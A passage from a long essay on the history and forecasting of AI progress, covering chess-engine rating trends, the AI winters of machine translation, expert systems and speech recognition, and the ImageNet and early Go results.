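On this measure, Deep Blue played no better in the match it won than in the match it lost, and Kasparov played about equally well in both. The method is biased toward moves that Rybka 3 would have chosen, and the ranges are wide enough that Deep Blue may have improved between the matches. But nothing in the moves suggests a leap in 1997. Top players were still drawing matches against the best commercial programs in 2003. By 2009, Pocket Fritz, a program running on a mobile phone, could score 9½ out of 10 in a tournament.

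### Fifty points a year

Several estimates of the long-run rate agree fairly well. In 1994 the computer scientist L. Stephen Coles calculated about 40 points a year since 1960. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, charted a rise from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, or about 46 a year. Grace found 50 a year in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list between 1985 and 2007. According to AI Impacts, the top rating on that list rose from 2,902 in 2006 to 3,558 in July 2020, or 47 a year. The estimates cover overlapping periods, and AI Impacts could not find where the ratings from the 1950s came from, so the later part of the curve is much more secure.

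The Swedish association plays thousands of games between programs on standard computers, at tournament speed. AI Impacts fitted a straight line to the association's rating for the best program at the end of each year, and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress from 1984 to 2018. It took the ratings from Wikipedia's copy of the list and did not check them against the originals.

The curve is less smooth over short periods. The largest irregularity came in 2008, when the top Swedish rating jumped by four years' worth of progress. The association's new computers added 120 points to the average program's rating, but two other rating lists also jumped at about the same time, and their hardware hadn't changed. Grace concludes that the new program, Deep Rybka 3, also contributed to the jump. The top Swedish rating then barely moved until 2012, by which time it was close to where 50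 points a year would have put it. A forecast based only on the average rate would therefore have been accurate over ten years but poor over two.

The gains can't continue forever if perfect play has a finite rating. *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, 2026) puts the ceiling at about 4,000, because Friedel thinks chess is a draw with perfect play and a strong enough player can always get that draw. Regan shows how to calculate such a ceiling. If a program rated 3,500 could draw one game in ten against any opponent, it would always score at least 5%, so no opponent could earn a rating more than about 510 points higher by playing it. If it could draw half its games, the limit would be only about 190 points higher. Nobody knows what fraction it could draw, so 4,000 is a guess, but the argument for some ceiling is sound if chess is a draw.

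### Old programs on new machines, and the reverse

Grace's estimate that hardware supplied about half of the gain is easy to reproduce. If speed doubles every two years and each doubling adds 30 to 60 points, hardware supplies 15 to 30 of the 50 points gained each year. But the result depends heavily on how many points each doubling adds. Moravec credits a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore, which is about 23 doublings. At 30 points each, those doublings would account for about 700 of the 1,900 points gained by 1997, and at 60 points each, about 1,400. At the 77 points implied by Thompson's experiment, they would account for nearly all of the gain, leaving almost nothing for better programming. Grace calls a similar result for 1978 to 1989 implausible.

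Running different programs on the same hardware avoids this problem. In one comparison on equivalent computers, Komodo, a leading program of 2013, rated 256 points above the best program of 2006, a gain of about 37 points a year from programming alone. Regan also describes an experiment in which a current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times faster. Fifty times the speed is 5.6 doublings, which would add 170 to 340 points at the usual rates, so a decade of better programming must have added more than that.

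The most detailed experiment, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, repeatedly halved the thinking time of Stockfish 8, a program from 2016. Each version played 100 to 1,000 games against the next.

| Positions examined per move | Estimated Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

Each row has one sixteenth of the computing of the row above. The first cut lowers the rating by 97 points and the last by 899, so a fixed gain per doubling is only a rough rule. Stockfish 8 reached about 2,800 while searching 68,000 positions per move, while Deep Thought needed over 150 million to reach 2,552. The ratings come from different pools and programs count positions differently, but those differences can't explain a gap of more than two thousandfold.

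By this estimate, Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on an ordinary 1997 PC, about ten years before the PC programs of the time did. The gap may have been longer, because the same experiment lists 6,200 positions a second for a 1995 Pentium, or 1.1 million in a three-minute move, which corresponds to a rating of about 3,200. The exact year is doubtful, since matching program speeds to old computers is error-prone and 1990s machines had little memory. Even so, PCs were fast enough for a world-class player long before anyone had written the program, so a forecast based on processor speed alone would have put a home-computer champion years too early.

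But programmers in 1997 could not simply have written Stockfish 8. Its developers check whether a change to the code helps by running thousands of fast games, and chess programmers now use massive testing of this kind to set the weights in their evaluation formulas. Faster computers made this testing possible, so they helped programmers write better programs as well as running those programs faster.

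Better programs also make speed more valuable. With 35 choices at each level, doubling the speed lets a program search about a fifth of a level deeper. With six choices the gain is two fifths of a level, and with two it is a whole level. The contributions of hardware and programming therefore don't simply add up, which helps explain why careful estimates of hardware's share differ so much. The reverse test in *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* measures how much new machines improve an old program, but not how much they improve a new one or help the people writing it. Grace's wider survey has the same difficulty. Across her six fields, which included logic problems, factoring, physics simulation and machine learning as well as games, she found that better algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware did, with a similar split in Go.

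The largest recent change was in evaluation. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to judge positions with a neural network by playing against itself, and Stockfish added its own network with version 12 in 2020. These networks replaced much of the formula that people had refined by hand since Shannon's time. The change did not obviously break the trend. AI Impacts estimates AlphaZero's rating at just under 3,500, based on a small graph with unclear labels, and a conventional program topped the Swedish list at 3,529 two years later. The study of jumps stops in 2018, so it doesn't cover Stockfish's change. But at 50 points a year, a gain would have to exceed 500 points to count as ten years of progress, and perfect play may be less than 500 points above the best programs.

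### The forecasts against the record

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Main basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer is world champion within ten years | Early programs and the pace of research | It took 40 years |
| McCarthy and Michie | 1968 | A program can beat Levy by 1978 | Judgement | Deep Thought beat him in 1989 |
| Levy | 1973 | He would still win the bet if it ran to 1988 | Lack of new concepts | Probably right, by about a year |
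| Berliner and colleagues | 1990 | Deeper search without more chess knowledge will not produce a champion in any foreseeable time | Programs playing themselves | Deep Blue won seven years later |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | A basic search of 14 or 15 levels will reach a rating of 3,400 | Rating gain per level | Moravec's chart puts Deep Blue at 13 levels and 2,700 to 2,750 |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | A computer is world champion around 1998 | Trend in ratings | One year late |

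Simon and Newell's forecast required programs to gain about 190 Elo points a year, four times the actual rate. They had no way to see this, since complete chess programs had barely begun to exist and the World Chess Federation did not adopt Elo ratings until about 1971. They based their forecast on the belief that they had "the elements of a theory" of how people solve problems by rules of thumb, and that computers could soon use the same methods. The machines that eventually won relied much more on examining enormous numbers of positions.

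McCarthy's side of the bet was also too optimistic, by eleven years. A straight line through the endpoints of Moravec's chart reaches Levy's rating of 2,380 in about 1990, a year after Deep Thought beat him. Levy's prediction about the bet held up better than his reasoning. He doubted that programs would improve much because he had seen no conceptual progress in two decades, and he speculated that none would become an International Master, the title below grandmaster, before 2000. But Deep Thought reached a grandmaster's rating by 1989, largely through faster search.

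In 1984, a panel at a computing conference still could not agree on whether a machine would ever defeat the best human player. Yet Belle and Cray Blitz had recently passed a rating of 2,200, about 600 points below the champion. At 40 to 50 points a year, a program would close that gap in 12 to 15 years, between about 1995 and 1998.

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil considered how far ahead a program would have to look to play like a world champion, and extended the trend in program ratings, about 45 points a year, until it met the champion's nearly fixed rating. Simon and Newell had forecast about as far into the future, but Kurzweil came closer. He had three decades of results to extrapolate from and knew what rating a program had to reach.

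A rating trend alone was not enough for a reliable forecast. The two teams that made forecasts in 1990 both measured how much their machines gained from searching deeper, but they reached opposite conclusions. Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, warned that such projections had repeatedly overestimated the real gain, and Hsu's figure of 3,400 did turn out to be too high. But Berliner underestimated how soon a machine would be good enough. His forecast applied only if programs gained no more chess knowledge, and IBM improved Deep Blue's evaluation as well as its speed.

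Kurzweil's forecast was off by only one year if Deep Blue's match win counts as the milestone. AI Impacts points out that winning a six-game match doesn't prove that Deep Blue had the higher rating. On the Swedish list, the best program didn't pass the highest human rating until 2006, eight years after Kurzweil's date. A forecaster can therefore project the curve well and still miss the milestone by most of a decade, depending on which result counts.

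### Whether chess is a special case

Chess is one of the few skills for which a company has built a supercomputer to beat a single opponent. Special machines brought the victory forward, and the ratings give a rough idea of how far. In 1984 the best home computer on the Swedish list was rated 1,631, while Belle and Cray Blitz were above 2,200. The scales aren't identical, but the difference equals about eleven years of progress. Deep Blue's victory came nine years before the crossing on the Swedish list. IBM's money therefore explains much of why the milestone came in 1997, but not the steady slope of the Swedish list, which comes from programs running on ordinary computers.

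Chess also has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so programmers can easily test a change, keep it if it helps, and try another. Grace warns that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones, particularly when people use the measurements to guide their work. She thinks figures like hers probably overstate the progress that people care about. This objection seems right, and it limits what we can predict about other fields from the chess curve. A field without a reliable score could advance just as regularly, but nobody would have ratings to project a date from.

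The hope that a chess champion would be intelligent in other ways fared worst. Some people had long seen chess skill as a sign of general intelligence, and Shannon had hoped that work on chess would help solve harder problems. But many of the techniques that made Deep Blue strong depend on having a complete list of legal moves and a clear result at the end. AlphaZero's method did carry over to Go and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, which also have both. In their 1957 address, Simon and Newell gave the example of an executive trying to word a sick-leave policy as a problem beyond the methods of the day, and it was still beyond Deep Blue when it beat Kasparov forty years later.

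## The AI winters: what stopped and what did not

While chess programs were gaining 40 to 50 rating points a year, much of the rest of AI went through two "AI winters", periods in which funding for AI and confidence in it fell sharply. Popular histories usually date the first from 1974 to 1980 and the second from 1987 into the 1990s. The winters are the best-known evidence against steady progress, but funding cuts, loss of confidence and a halt in technical improvement did not always happen together.

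### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

The first large funding cut was in machine translation, before either of the usual dates for the AI winters. American agencies had paid for machine translation research since 1954, mainly because they wanted to read Soviet science. In 1964 they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to evaluate the research. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) lists $19.8 million of government support: $11.9 million from the Department of Defense, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA.

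The committee concluded that no machine had yet translated general scientific text without human help, and that "none is in immediate prospect". After eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output, and the process was slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. In one test with physics texts, readers of uncorrected machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. There was also no shortage of human translators. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 registered and no requests for a full-time translator.

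In January 1954, Georgetown and IBM demonstrated a translation program that produced sentences such as "TNT is produced from coal." Ten years later, four programs translated a Russian article on space biology, and the results were harder to read than the 1954 sentences. Two of the programs listed "onion/bow" among the seeds of higher plants, because the Russian word means both and they couldn't use the context to choose between them. The early demonstration had used simple or selected text, and ALPAC called such results "deceptively encouraging". Victor Yngve, who worked on translation at MIT, thought a machine would have to understand what it was translating, and that nobody could guess how soon that would be possible.

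Pierce wanted research on language to continue, and recommended $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. This was more than the agencies had spent on machine translation in an average year. But Hutchins (1996) points out that most of the funded research on language processing at the time was full-scale machine translation, so a cut there affected most of the field. Nelson (1967) found only a small number of American institutions with projects left. The translation company Pangeanic says the report's impact is sometimes exaggerated, since work continued at Wayne State University and elsewhere. The Air Force also ran its translation machine until 1970 and then replaced it with a newer program.

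Capability seems to have stalled too, although nobody measured it regularly. In *Machine Translation*, Locke (1975) judged that computers still could not predict meaning, the same obstacle researchers had described in 1966.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside AI, for his view of the field. He spent two months on his survey, which the Council published with several responses in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

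Lighthill approved of automation with a definite purpose and of computer models of the brain. He saw much less value in the robots and general problem-solving programs that AI researchers hoped would connect the two. He wrote that the money spent on research into machine recognition of ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and that handwriting recognition seemed completely out of reach.

His general explanation was what he called the combinatorial explosion. As a program's stock of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its parts grows much faster. If a program has to find the five facts that together solve a problem, and has 100 facts to choose from, there are about 75 million possible groups of five. If each group takes 100 instructions to check, a 1-MIPS computer can check them all in about two hours. With 1,000 facts, there are 8.25 trillion groups, and the same computer needs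 26 years. Searching ten times as many facts in roughly the original two hours would therefore take a computer 100,000 times as fast.

McCarthy replied in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that AI researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning, and that heuristics, rules of thumb for narrowing a search, are meant to reduce it. If a heuristic can pick out the 20 relevant facts from the 1,000, only 15,504 groups remain, and even the slow computer can check them in under two seconds. Lighthill agreed that programs with a lot of built-in human knowledge could work, but he was disappointed that each one worked only on its own kind of problem.

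The example supports McCarthy on what a single program can do, and Lighthill on how hard it is to make programs general. Someone has to supply the rule that picks out the 20 facts, and a rule for chemistry won't help with translation. Combinatorial explosion also doesn't prevent steady progress. The number of positions explodes in chess too, yet exponentially faster computers steadily raised programs' ratings. But in a field where a useful program needs thousands of times as much knowledge, such steady gains could take a very long time to matter.

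A retrospective overview on the Chilton Computing website, which republished the Lighthill report, describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade among Britain's academic establishment, including the funding body. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the historian Thomas Haigh says the report was commissioned to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. If he is right, the cuts are weak evidence of how AI was progressing, because the funders had an outcome in mind before Lighthill began work.

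### Early forecasts and Dreyfus's objection

The critics could cite many failed predictions. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. Scientists who wrote to Lighthill in 1972 thought that an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a human was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

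None of this happened on time. Simon's forecast was due by 1985, but the best-known commercial AI programs then each applied hand-written rules to one narrow task. McCarthy blamed some of the field's published forecasts on researchers who had invented a general scheme for problem-solving and believed that any human knowledge would fit into it. He wrote that they might have met their dates if they had been right about their schemes. He declined to set a date even for master-level chess, despite his bet with Levy, because he couldn't see how to predict when someone would solve the remaining problem.

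The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought AI researchers had made a more basic mistake than getting the dates wrong. In the 1960s, and at greater length in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, he described a pattern in which researchers quickly solved a simple version of a problem, called it a first step, and then stalled. Calling it a first step assumes that more steps of the same kind lead to the goal. Dreyfus compared this to climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon. He thought the harder versions of these problems required a background understanding of the world that people don't store as facts and rules, so adding more facts and rules would not solve them.

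Machine translation fits his description well, and so does SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for his 1971 thesis. SHRDLU could answer questions such as whether anything was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than the thing supporting it. However, it could only talk about a simulated table of blocks. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted its famous dialogue, and that the program was never reliable even within that small world.

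Chess is the counterexample. The weak programs of the 1950s began a continuous improvement that led to the world champion's defeat by Deep Blue, which still used Shannon's basic plan. We can't tell from a single early success whether such improvement will follow. Chess stands out because it has a long series of measurements, each higher than the last. Neither Simon and Minsky nor the people who expected general intelligence to take centuries had comparable measurements for it.

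Moravec reports that by the late 1990s many veterans of the field scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and thought a few centuries more believable. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks said that nobody talked about replicating the full range of human intelligence any more. Expectations had therefore shifted by a century or more in one generation, much more than any change in the machines would justify.

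### Who lost money in the 1970s

The largest funder of AI in the United States was the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). Most of its AI money went to a few universities, especially MIT and Stanford. Technology's Stories links the agency's cuts in the early 1970s to promises that AI's pioneers had failed to keep. But Moravec also mentions the end of the Vietnam War, after which support for all kinds of military research fell. Haigh adds a 1973 law that barred the agency from funding research without a direct military purpose, which Congress passed because it worried about the military's power over universities. A laboratory could therefore lose its grant even if its research had not slowed down.

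Haigh goes further and denies that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of the main professional group for AI researchers, part of the Association for Computing Machinery, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, supposedly the worst years of the first winter. The association as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. An international AI conference in 1977 drew nearly 1,000 people.

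Joining a society costs little, so these membership figures are weak evidence about grants, but they do show that the number of people interested in AI was not shrinking. Haigh suggests that the winter seemed general because the slowdown hit the famous laboratories hardest, and people from those laboratories later wrote the memoirs. His argument is convincing for the field as a whole, but it doesn't apply to Edinburgh or machine translation.

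### The expert-system boom and its collapse

The second winter followed a much bigger boom. Researchers had concluded that programs needed knowledge as well as clever reasoning, partly, according to Haigh, in response to critics such as Dreyfus. This led to expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as "if this, then that" rules. To build one, an engineer interviewed a specialist, wrote down the rules, and ran the program on test cases. When it made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules that had caused it and asked the specialist what to change.

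MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe built at Stanford in the early 1970s, used about 600 rules to diagnose bacterial infections. Defense Media Network reports that it was right in 69% of test cases. The best-known commercial system was XCON, which the computer company DEC used to turn customers' orders into lists of parts. XCON began with 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

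Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes what followed. New companies sold software for building expert systems, and two firms that grew out of MIT sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the main AI programming language. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project to build computers that people could use in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who led much of the work on expert systems, warned that America would lose the computer industry without a national programme of its own. Britain launched the Alvey programme, Europe launched ESPRIT, and in 1983 DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative, with a self-driving military vehicle as one of its test cases.

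In 1984, while the boom was still growing, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case to a conference panel. He said that within five years the autonomous vehicles might "fail to roll", Japan might give up, the new companies might fail, and it might become impossible to get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people were calling this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. McDermott thought his worst case was unlikely, but much of it came true roughly on schedule. DARPA abandoned the vehicle project at the end of 1987. The market for Lisp workstations collapsed at about the same time, as cheaper, ordinary workstations became fast enough to run the same programs. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999.

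XCON kept working, but expert systems, which were meant to reduce the need for experts, required new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Few companies could afford that, especially as the boom had driven up the wages of AI specialists. The expert-system winter was therefore mainly a collapse of the market and of people's hopes for it. Companies kept using rule-based programs under other names, such as "business logic".

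### Speech recognition through both winters

The clearest record of capability across both winters comes from speech recognition. Bell Laboratories had systems that recognised single spoken digits in the 1950s, and in 1972 Lighthill still thought that programs could learn from many different speakers only if the vocabulary was about that small. National Academies Press' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* describes a much more ambitious programme that ARPA had started by then. Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office, wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers persuaded him to aim for 1,000 words, a limited number of speakers, a restricted subject and a quiet room. He committed $3 million a year for five years from 1971.

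| Date | System | What it recognised | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Bell Laboratories | Ten digits, spoken singly | Laboratory equipment |
| 1976 | HARPY, Carnegie Mellon | About 1,000 words, with limits on speaker and subject | Research computer |
| 1984 | IBM | 5,000 words | Mainframe, working overnight on each sentence |
| 1992 | Sphinx II, Carnegie Mellon | Several thousand words of continuous speech from any English speaker | 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special circuits |
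| Late 1990s | Dragon NaturallySpeaking | Continuous dictation | Home computer |

HARPY came closest to the goals for 1976 and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance, and the results were disputed. ARPA, the main government sponsor, ended the programme without funding the five more years that Roberts had planned, and did not fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984. IBM and other companies continued their work in the meantime, and the technology kept improving.

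Conditions changed from one system to the next, so the table doesn't track a single metric. A plot of only the number of words would show a jump in the 1970s and almost no increase between 1984 and 1992. In those years researchers were making the programs work for any speaker and run fast enough to use, which mattered more than extra words to anyone who wanted to dictate a letter.

### Moravec's thirty-year freeze

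Moravec blames the stall on the 1-MIPS computers that AI researchers used for thirty years. He shows that their price fell greatly while their speed hardly changed.

| Period | Typical computer | Approximate cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | As much as a 1998 supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
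| 1970s | PDP-10 | Not given | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

In the 1950s the few AI centres had some of the world's largest computers. After the first reasoning and translation programs disappointed people, the Soviet satellite Sputnik kept American funding going, but it paid only for medium-sized machines. In the 1970s the laboratories used ageing equipment, and in the 1980s many more groups shared the money. So each time computers improved, researchers bought cheaper ones of the same speed. Moravec says they did this mainly out of necessity, but partly out of habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough.

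This fits well with Haigh's membership figures. The field used better hardware to give more people a computer rather than to run each program faster. The number of researchers grew while the instructions per second available to each program stayed flat.

Moravec uses chess as his comparison. A win at chess was good publicity, so companies such as IBM, Cray and AT&T lent or built their best machines for it. By his estimate, Deep Blue's chess circuits did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 6,000 times the speed available to a typical AI program in 1998. Chess ratings rose through both winters. He says oil exploration and intelligence gathering also had regular access to the largest computers, though much of that work was secret.

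The comparison is suggestive, but chess programmers also had fixed rules and a clear score to guide them. Moravec is too harsh on the rest of the field when he says that it "marked time" for thirty years, since MYCIN and HARPY both date from the freeze. If computers stayed near 1 MIPS, the improvement in speech recognition from ten digits to 1,000 words must have come mostly from better methods.

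### Speed, data or the wrong approach

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative in effect relied on an explanation like Moravec's. Its planners assumed that existing approaches to expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and only needed better hardware. War on the Rocks describes the plan as a pyramid, with microelectronics at the bottom and AI at the top. When much faster computers arrived in the 1990s, speech recognition improved greatly, but the expert-system industry did not revive. Faster hardware would not have solved the problem of writing the systems' rules and keeping them up to date.

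Speech recognition systems, unlike expert systems, could learn from data. In Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, Haigh describes how an IBM group under Fred Jelinek gave up trying to write the rules of language. Its program used a hidden Markov model, which estimates from a large body of text how likely each word is to follow another. If a sound could be either "flour" or "flower", the program could choose the word that more often follows the words before it, without understanding what either word meant.

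But the method needed data that faster computers could not supply. It required an enormous amount of text, which was hard to find before the web. IBM got most of its text by luck, having transcribed 100 million words of legal documents into machine-readable form while defending itself in an antitrust case. Sphinx II learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers, whom Carnegie Mellon rewarded with pizza and ice cream.

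Fashion also held back research on machine learning. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the simplest neural networks could recognise only a limited range of patterns, and by the early 1980s the leading AI textbooks hardly mentioned neural networks. A widely read paper on how to train larger ones appeared only in 1986, and their real revival came much later. Haigh notes that IBM didn't regard Jelinek's work as AI. Part of the apparent stall therefore comes from counting only what people called AI at the time.

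Even so, the right method also needed fast computers. IBM's 1984 system took all night to process each sentence. If that means ten hours for a sentence that takes five seconds to say, it was about 7,000 times too slow, or 13 doublings of computer speed. At one doubling every 12 to 18 months, computers would have become fast enough between 1997 and about 2003. Dictation software for home computers was usable by the end of the 1990s. The calculation is rough, and since home computers started out much slower than IBM's mainframe, better programming must have made up part of the difference. But it suggests that once researchers had the method and the data, when dictation became usable depended largely on hardware.

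### Whether the freeze rescues steady progress

Even if the winters are compatible with Moravec's view that faster computers drive AI, they make it much harder to forecast when AI will reach a given skill. A forecaster in 1960 who expected AI programs to share in the growth of general computing power would have predicted that they would run at about 100,000 MIPS by 1990. They actually ran at 1 MIPS that year, and if their speed had then doubled every year, they would not have reached 100,000 MIPS until about 2007. To avoid this 17-year error, the forecaster would have had to predict how the Vietnam War would affect research budgets and how many new groups would want computers.

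So he does concede that progress depended on money, at least until 1990. It also depended on who spent the money. IBM's money kept speech recognition research going after ARPA stopped funding it, while nearly $20 million of government money had not produced usable machine translation.

After 1990, the speed of the computers used for AI depended much less on AI funding. A 1-MIPS computer now cost only $1,000, and researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper, so their machines got faster as ordinary computers did. By Moravec's figures, the typical AI program ran at 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998, while conference attendance was still falling and grants were hard to get. In 1996, in the middle of the second winter, the electronics company NCR began selling cheque-reading machines that used a neural network from Bell Laboratories to read handwritten digits, a small part of the handwriting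 problem that Lighthill had thought completely out of reach.

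## Image recognition in 2012 and Go in 2016: two apparent leaps

The cheque-reading machine that NCR sold in 1996 used a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images. In 2012 a much larger network of the same type won a photograph-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in 2016 a program built around such networks beat one of the world's best Go players. People who expect AI to advance in leaps often cite these two wins.

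### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs, sorted into more than 20,000 categories by people recruited over the internet. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) attributes much of ImageNet's influence to a yearly contest that began in 2010, because the contest made programs directly comparable. Every team trained its program on the same 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories and then tested it on new pictures. A program could make five guesses for each picture, and the picture counted as an error only if all five were wrong.

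| Year | Winner | Error | Fall in error per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Features designed by hand | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Features designed by hand | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 36% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 21% |

The 2011 figure comes from *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), which also shows how quickly researchers changed their methods. Nobody entered a deep neural network in 2010 or 2011. AlexNet was the only one in 2012, and by 2014 nearly every entry was a deep neural network.

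Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. Earlier winners had chosen by hand which image features their programs measured, such as the direction of edges, and the programs learned only how to combine them. AlexNet, a convolutional network, learned the features too. This kind of network slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across the picture and records how well each patch matches it. The next layer applies its own filters to those results, so later layers can respond to larger and more complicated shapes.

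The filters start as random numbers. During training, the network predicts a picture's category. The training program then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each number contributed to the error, and changes every number slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this over the whole collection of pictures many times.

AlexNet had five layers of filters and 60 million adjustable numbers, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. That is about 50 numbers for every training picture, enough for the network to memorise the pictures instead of learning what a leopard looks like. To prevent this, its designers switched off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit could depend on any other.

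### An old method that had to wait

The basic method was well over a decade old. By 1998, convolutional networks misread fewer than 1% of handwritten digits in a standard test. But Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton, three pioneers of deep learning, later wrote that most researchers in computer vision and machine learning had "largely forsaken" these networks until the 2012 contest.

Computing power explains much of the wait. Training AlexNet took a little under a week on two graphics cards made for video games. If computing per dollar doubled every 18 months, cards of the same price would have needed about 20 months in 2002, and more than ten years in 1998. Researchers also have to train a network many times before they find a design that works, and Moravec's estimates of the computing needed to perform a skill don't include that repeated training.

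So image recognition supports his view that good ideas can be useless until computers are fast enough. It gives less support to the idea that the price of computing can be used to predict when machines will gain a skill. Learning to recognise photographs takes far more labelled examples than learning ten digits, and ordinary improvements in computers would not have provided the labels. ImageNet came out only in 2009. By the same rough calculation, a training run would have taken less than four weeks that year, so the hardware was probably good enough for the first contest. The teams that entered in 2010 and 2011 used other methods because they thought those would do better.

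Their choice made the advance look more sudden than it might have. Suppose an old method is improving slowly while a new one starts out worse but improves quickly. If people test both every year, the record follows the old method until the new one catches up, then climbs faster without jumping. If nobody tests the new method until it is far ahead, the record jumps. A neural network entered in 2010 might have done no better than the winner, but it would have given forecasters an earlier result to extrapolate from.

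### How far AlexNet was ahead of the trend

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump using the error rate, its logarithm and its reciprocal. The last two give more weight to improvements near zero, because cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% is harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%.

| Measure | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Years of earlier progress in 2012 | Years ahead of schedule |
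|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 1 divided by the error | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | 6 |

None of these reaches the ten years the project requires for a discontinuity. However, the trend is based on only two contests, so it reflects a single year's gain. The organisers also changed the categories between 2010 and 2011 and again before 2012, although *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) argues that the results are still comparable because the scale stayed the same.

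The verdict depends on whether the old trend includes the second-best entry of 2012. That entry had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so the older methods had stopped improving. With it included, the error was falling by only one percentage point a year, and AlexNet was about 8 years ahead of the trend when measured by the error rate, 11 by its logarithm and 15 by its reciprocal. The three published calculations do show no discontinuity above ten years, but that is weak evidence that progress was smooth.

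The first table suggests instead that the main change in 2012 was in the speed of progress. AlexNet cut the error by 36% in a year, and the contest's winners cut it by an average of 36% a year over the next two years. The new speed lasted until the error was close to zero.

Anyone extrapolating in 2011 from the first two ImageNet contests would have expected programs to match human accuracy years later than they did. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* reports that the better of the people who took the test had an error rate of 5.1%. A straight line through the first two contests reaches that level in about 2020, and assuming the same percentage fall every year gives about 2029. ResNet got there in 2015, three years after AlexNet became the first entry to beat AI Impacts' estimate for a human beginner. Chess programs took 49 years to make comparable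 progress. However, the 5.1% figure is one person's score at sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, a much narrower task than seeing.

### Go before AlphaGo

Go has a much longer record than ImageNet. Players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 80. Besides requiring a larger search, Go has nothing like the piece values that show roughly who is winning in chess. Alpha-beta search never worked well in Go.

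A stronger Go player can even up a game by giving the opponent extra stones at the start, so handicaps can be used to measure progress. One stone corresponds to roughly one amateur rank, or dan. In her 2013 survey, Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. The early records are poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments. Improvement was also uneven. In a yearly challenge against strong young trainees, the handicap a program needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and did not fall at all over another three years.

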